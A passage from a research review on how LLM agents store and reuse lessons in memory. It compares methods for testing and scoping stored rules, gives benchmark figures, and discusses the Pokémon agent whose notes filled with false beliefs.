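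Replay shows that a lesson has its intended effect, but not that the lesson is right. The model labels the decision as good or bad after the run. If it wrongly credits a useless inspection of the microwave for a success, a lesson recommending the inspection can pass both tests. Replay also covers only the situation that produced the lesson, so it cannot show whether the lesson will mislead the agent elsewhere. In ALFWorld, Anchor compares only the first token of each action, roughly the verb, so it cannot detect a lesson that sends the agent to a different cabinet.

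Anchor requires the model to do two extra calculations for each candidate lesson, but it still used about 34% fewer tokens than ReasoningBank on WebShop, including those used to build the memory. Shorter runs probably helped, since Anchor averaged 5.3 steps per task and ReasoningBank 6.6. The larger obstacle is that Anchor needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide, and a list of possible actions, which open-ended work rarely has.

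### Limiting where the agent retrieves a lesson

A lesson that passes a test on one kind of task can still do harm on another. Cheng and colleagues isolated this effect with the boundary rule, using the agent's saved answers from eight sequences of tasks and varying only which tasks received the rule. The average score was 71.3% when every task received it, 77.5% when none did, and 81.6% when only boundary tasks did. Limiting the rule to boundary tasks prevented harm to other tasks by design, because the agent worked on those without it.

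In a larger test, the agent worked through 27 sequences of 12 rounds, and the model proposed one rule per round. The researchers compared three ways of deciding which rules to store. The strictest required a reliable improvement on tests the model had not seen, with no meaningful loss on earlier kinds of task. These are the scores on a separate set of tasks at the end, where an agent that stored nothing scored 76.4%:

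| Rules stored | Used on every task | Used only on the kind of task they came from |
|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 67.8% | 94.0% |
| Those that passed a simple check on visible examples | 74.6% | 95.3% |
| Those that passed the strict tests | 74.3% | 86.2% |

The agent always ended below its no-memory score with shared rules and above it with limited rules, even when nobody tested them. Strict tests lowered the final score of the agent with limited rules because they rejected many useful proposals. They did prevent immediate damage. None of the 63 rules that passed lowered the next score, whereas 24 of 321 did when the agent stored every proposal. Strict tests also required about four times as many model calls (22,113 instead of 5,265). At normal prices, the 27 sequences with strict tests would have cost about $3.

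The limit depends on the agent recognizing the kind of task, and in these tests the agent received the correct label. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately retrieved rules for the wrong kind of task, the final score fell from 86.2% to 68.6%, lower than with no stored rules. An agent that always retrieved some rule would therefore have to choose correctly at least 44% of the time to benefit. With a classifier that guessed the kind of task and used the starting instructions when unsure, the agent scored 80.5%.

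Limiting the scope of rules gave no clear benefit with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, which already scored 90.9% without memory. This was a poor test, because 417 of the model's 972 replies contained no usable rule, mostly after hitting a length limit. The nine kinds of task were also clearly distinct. Real tasks often overlap, and strict limits on scope would then block the transfer of useful lessons, such as the general advice that helped coding agents across projects in *Memory Transfer Learning*.

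### Cases from agents in use

Evidence from outside benchmarks is scarce. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes an agent playing Pokémon whose goals and running summary became filled with false beliefs about the game. These beliefs could take a long time to clear and could make the agent fixate on impossible goals. Their persistence resembles that of the false claim about a metal pot, which survived several rewrites in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

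The Pokémon case makes it more credible that such errors occur in long, unscripted runs. It cannot show how common they are, because it involves one game and a memory used within a single playthrough, and people tend to write up the most striking failures. It also does not show how much the notes contributed, since the model might have made the same mistake without them. Testing this would require restarting from the same point in the game with the false notes removed.

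Reports from users are also biased, because people can report only the failures they notice. They will probably notice an agent stuck in a game for hours, but may never notice that an assistant drafted a plausible email to the wrong gym. Zhu and colleagues took all their measurements from generated conversations, and they leave it to future work to check their four kinds of ageing against records from deployed agents. Developers could make such records far more useful by saving dated copies of the memory along with what the agent retrieved for each task. They could then rerun a failed task without a suspect note, which would be much better evidence of what went wrong than the agent's own explanation.
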